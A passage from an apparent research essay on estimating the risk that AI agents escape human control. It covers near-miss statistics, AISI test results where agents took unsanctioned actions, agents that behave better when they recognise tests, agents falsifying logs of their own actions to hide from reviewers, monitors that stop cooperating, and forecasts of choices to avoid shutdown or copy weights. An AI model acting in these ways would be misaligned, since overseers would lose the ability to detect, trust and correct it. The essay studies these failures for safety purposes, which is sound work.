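| 1,100 | 0.09% | 0.009% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 2 |

Thirty successes reduce a thousandfold disagreement only to about 250-fold. Bringing the analysts within a factor of ten of each other would take about 1,100 incidents that came within one barrier of a catastrophe. No government would watch that many happen without forcing companies to change their systems, and each change would make the earlier incidents less relevant.

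The interlock in the reactor example had the same weakness, but its engineers could test it every month or look up data on similar devices. Nobody can stage a near-catastrophe to see whether society recovers. An analyst could instead use expert forecasts, such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed forecasters in May and June 2026 on the likelihood of harmful AI events. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, and thirty incidents a year reached the last barrier, the barrier's failure probability would have to be about 1 in 3,000. But a prior chosen this way makes the tree reproduce the experts' forecast, and thirty more successes would lower the estimate only from 1% to about 0.99% a year.

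Another problem is that a rate from a permissive hacking test clearly doesn't carry over to ordinary work, whatever the right number for the last barrier is. With the 8.5% from the AISI test and the invented record above, 0.26% of runs would reach the last barrier. Multiplying through the whole tree gives a chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 16,000 runs for the first analyst and 1 in 3.9 million for the second. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If each completed one such run a day, they would take more than 2,500 unsanctioned actions a day. The first analyst would expect about two catastrophes a day and the second would expect one every four months, but nothing like this has happened.

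### Models and safeguards that keep changing

Developers may replace a model within weeks, so a record from older models can mislead. For example, AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable.

Software, though, costs far less to test than a refinery. By the rule of three, showing that a model takes unsanctioned actions in fewer than 1 run in 1,000 requires about 3,000 runs without one, and a developer could repeat that for every version. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that analysts should revise a risk model when something important changes, such as when a much more capable system is released, and not only on fixed dates. A hierarchical model could also share data between versions. But the rates in the AISI test ranged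 from about 1% to 22%, so a prior based on those seven models would do little to narrow the estimate for an eighth.

Some barriers, such as firewalls, short-lived passwords and human reviewers, stay in place when the model changes, but their failure rates still depend on the model. A relief valve faces the same kind of pressure every year, while a more capable agent may find a hole in a firewall that its predecessor missed. Wisakanto and colleagues treat this as a central difference from ordinary engineering, because the system under assessment can discover and exploit failure modes that nobody knew about.

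The safeguards can also weaken without anyone deciding to change them. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a typical AI company that uses coding agents internally. They found that everyday variation in how people work can gradually make safeguards less accurate and less independent of one another. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a larger change, in which companies delegate AI research to agents until no person directs, reviews or authorises it. In the AISI incident, a person reading code was the barrier that held. If an AI takes over the review, the human reviewers' track record no longer applies.

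### Agents that behave differently when tested

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so test results may understate the danger. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of real runs, recognises 99% of tests, and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. In 10,000 tests, it would mistake about 100 for real work and misbehave in about one of them. An analyst who counted all 10,000 tests would estimate a failure rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times too low.

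The 8.5% could instead overstate how often the agents would attack people they knew to be real, because they may have attacked more freely if they believed the whole internet was part of the exercise. AISI does not know when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and calls the evidence so far mixed.

Developers could reduce this problem by taking their counts from real work, or by varying how realistic a test looks and measuring whether the agent's behaviour changes. Barriers that work whatever the agent believes would also help. AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. Even with these measures, an analyst would not know how an agent would behave in a situation that has never come up, such as a real opportunity to escape human control permanently.

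### Do warnings come before a catastrophe?

Updating on near misses assumes that a catastrophe would share most of its sequence of events with milder incidents. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on loss of control over AI, supports this by arguing that disasters that look sudden follow a long build-up of failures in the surrounding systems, and that losing control would be less of a single decisive moment than people imagine. Chemical accidents give this view some support, since a similar release occurred eleven years before the Texas City explosion.

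*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* distinguishes deviations, "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control, in increasing order of severity. It describes the incidents of 2026 as the first real cases of the bounded kind, and all of them arose from AI that companies were using internally. Milder failures have therefore come before the worst one, as the essay's argument suggests they would.

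This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who expect a catastrophe without warning can also expect unrelated small incidents before it. Suppose an analyst puts a 50% probability on catastrophes giving warning, and thinks the incidents of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening if they do and a 70% chance if they don't. The incidents would raise that probability only to 56%.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes how control could fail abruptly. People increasingly need AI systems to help them supervise other AI systems, and this works as long as they can catch and correct uncooperative behaviour. If they fall behind, they lose the AI tools they were using to keep up, and the loss of control becomes stable. Suppose AI monitors face 100 attempts at uncooperative behaviour a month and miss one every month for a year. That is 12 failures in 1,200 demands, or 1%.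 If the monitors themselves stop cooperating in the thirteenth month, the failure rate could jump to 100%, and nobody could have predicted the jump from the first year's record.

Concealment could even make the record look better as the danger grows. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that tried to falsify the records of their own actions succeeded in about 7% of attempts, according to Ozer and colleagues, so most attempts left evidence. If a later model succeeded in 99% of attempts, reviewers would find one attempt in every 100 instead of 93, and the formulas would show a large improvement. Bouke treats this as missing data that biases the estimated rates downward.

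People who expect warnings can reply that AI systems would probably get better at concealment in stages, so investigators would see many clumsy attempts before the successful ones. That seems likely for the systems of 2026, whose failures have been fairly visible. It is a reason to investigate every failed attempt at concealment, but not to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe when few incidents are detected. A fall in detected incidents is reassuring only if developers have also shown that they would have detected any that occurred, for example by planting violations for their monitors to find.

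### Forecasting rare behaviour from many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using a small test to predict how a model will behave over a far larger number of queries. They measure the probability that each test query gets a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of recording whether it got one. A query that the model nearly always refuses has some small probability of getting a harmful answer, so a test with no failures is still informative.

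They then convert each query's elicitation probability, p, to a score, −log(−log p). Under extreme value theory, the highest score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten most dangerous queries, which have the highest scores, and extend it. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. On that line, the worst of 10,000 would have a probability of about 1 in 460, the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the worst of a million about 1 in 15.

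Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores.

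They also forecast choices that favour gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's weights elsewhere. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant, gave it multiple-choice questions, and measured the probability that it chose the misaligned answer. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the average error was 14 points, against 18 for the simpler method. The advantage is therefore small in the case where a developer would most need a forecast.

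Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the number of test queries, while companies answer billions of queries a day. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The line is fitted to ten points, so a different sample of queries can change the forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it would do with real tools.

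In a precursor calculation, the method would estimate the first step of the tree for each new model without waiting for incidents, but it would not estimate how likely the barriers are to fail. A model that is a thousand times more likely to attempt an escape is not necessarily a thousand times more likely to cause a catastrophe. The probability that an attempt leads to a catastrophe may differ between models, and it depends on the steps with the least data.

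### Estimates that the records could support

Companies could estimate how often containment fails per thousand agent runs. Suppose a developer logs 10,000 runs of one model version on ordinary work, and in 12 of them the agent reaches a system it should not have been able to reach. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the estimate is 1.25 failures per thousand runs, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.0. This is as precise as many failure rates engineers use for plant equipment, and the developer could check it against a few more weeks of runs.

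The same records could be used to compare failure rates before and after a change. If failures fell from 12 in 5,000 runs to 4 in the next 5,000 after a new firewall was installed, the probability that the underlying failure rate had fallen would be about 98%, provided that the model and the mix of tasks had stayed the same. Where nobody can validate a whole risk model, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of it in this way, with controlled trials of individual steps.

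Staff can estimate how many violations monitoring misses by planting some. If monitors miss 20 of 200 planted cases, the estimated miss rate is about 10%, and the estimated total for the 12 containment failures found in the log rises to about 13. The planted cases have to resemble real ones, which is hard to achieve when an agent conceals its actions. Developers could also publish how long violations last before anyone stops them. In the AISI test, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July, so most of the delay was in noticing it.

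Published evidence doesn't yet allow even these estimates. Bouke examined 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026, and no evaluation gave everything needed to calculate the rates of success, safe stopping and escape. Only 20 of the evaluations recorded both safe stopping and violations, and 79 counted running out of attempts as failure. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment let the agent's action succeed. An action that a barrier blocks is much less likely to become a published incident, so this doesn't mean that containment fails 91% of the time.

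For this calculation, developers would have to record how and at which attempt each run ended, every blocked attempt in it, and the limit they had set in advance. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far, which would show how close a model in use is to a particular failure before it happens. A regulator could require a review when any of these figures passed a set level, without claiming to know the probability of a catastrophe.
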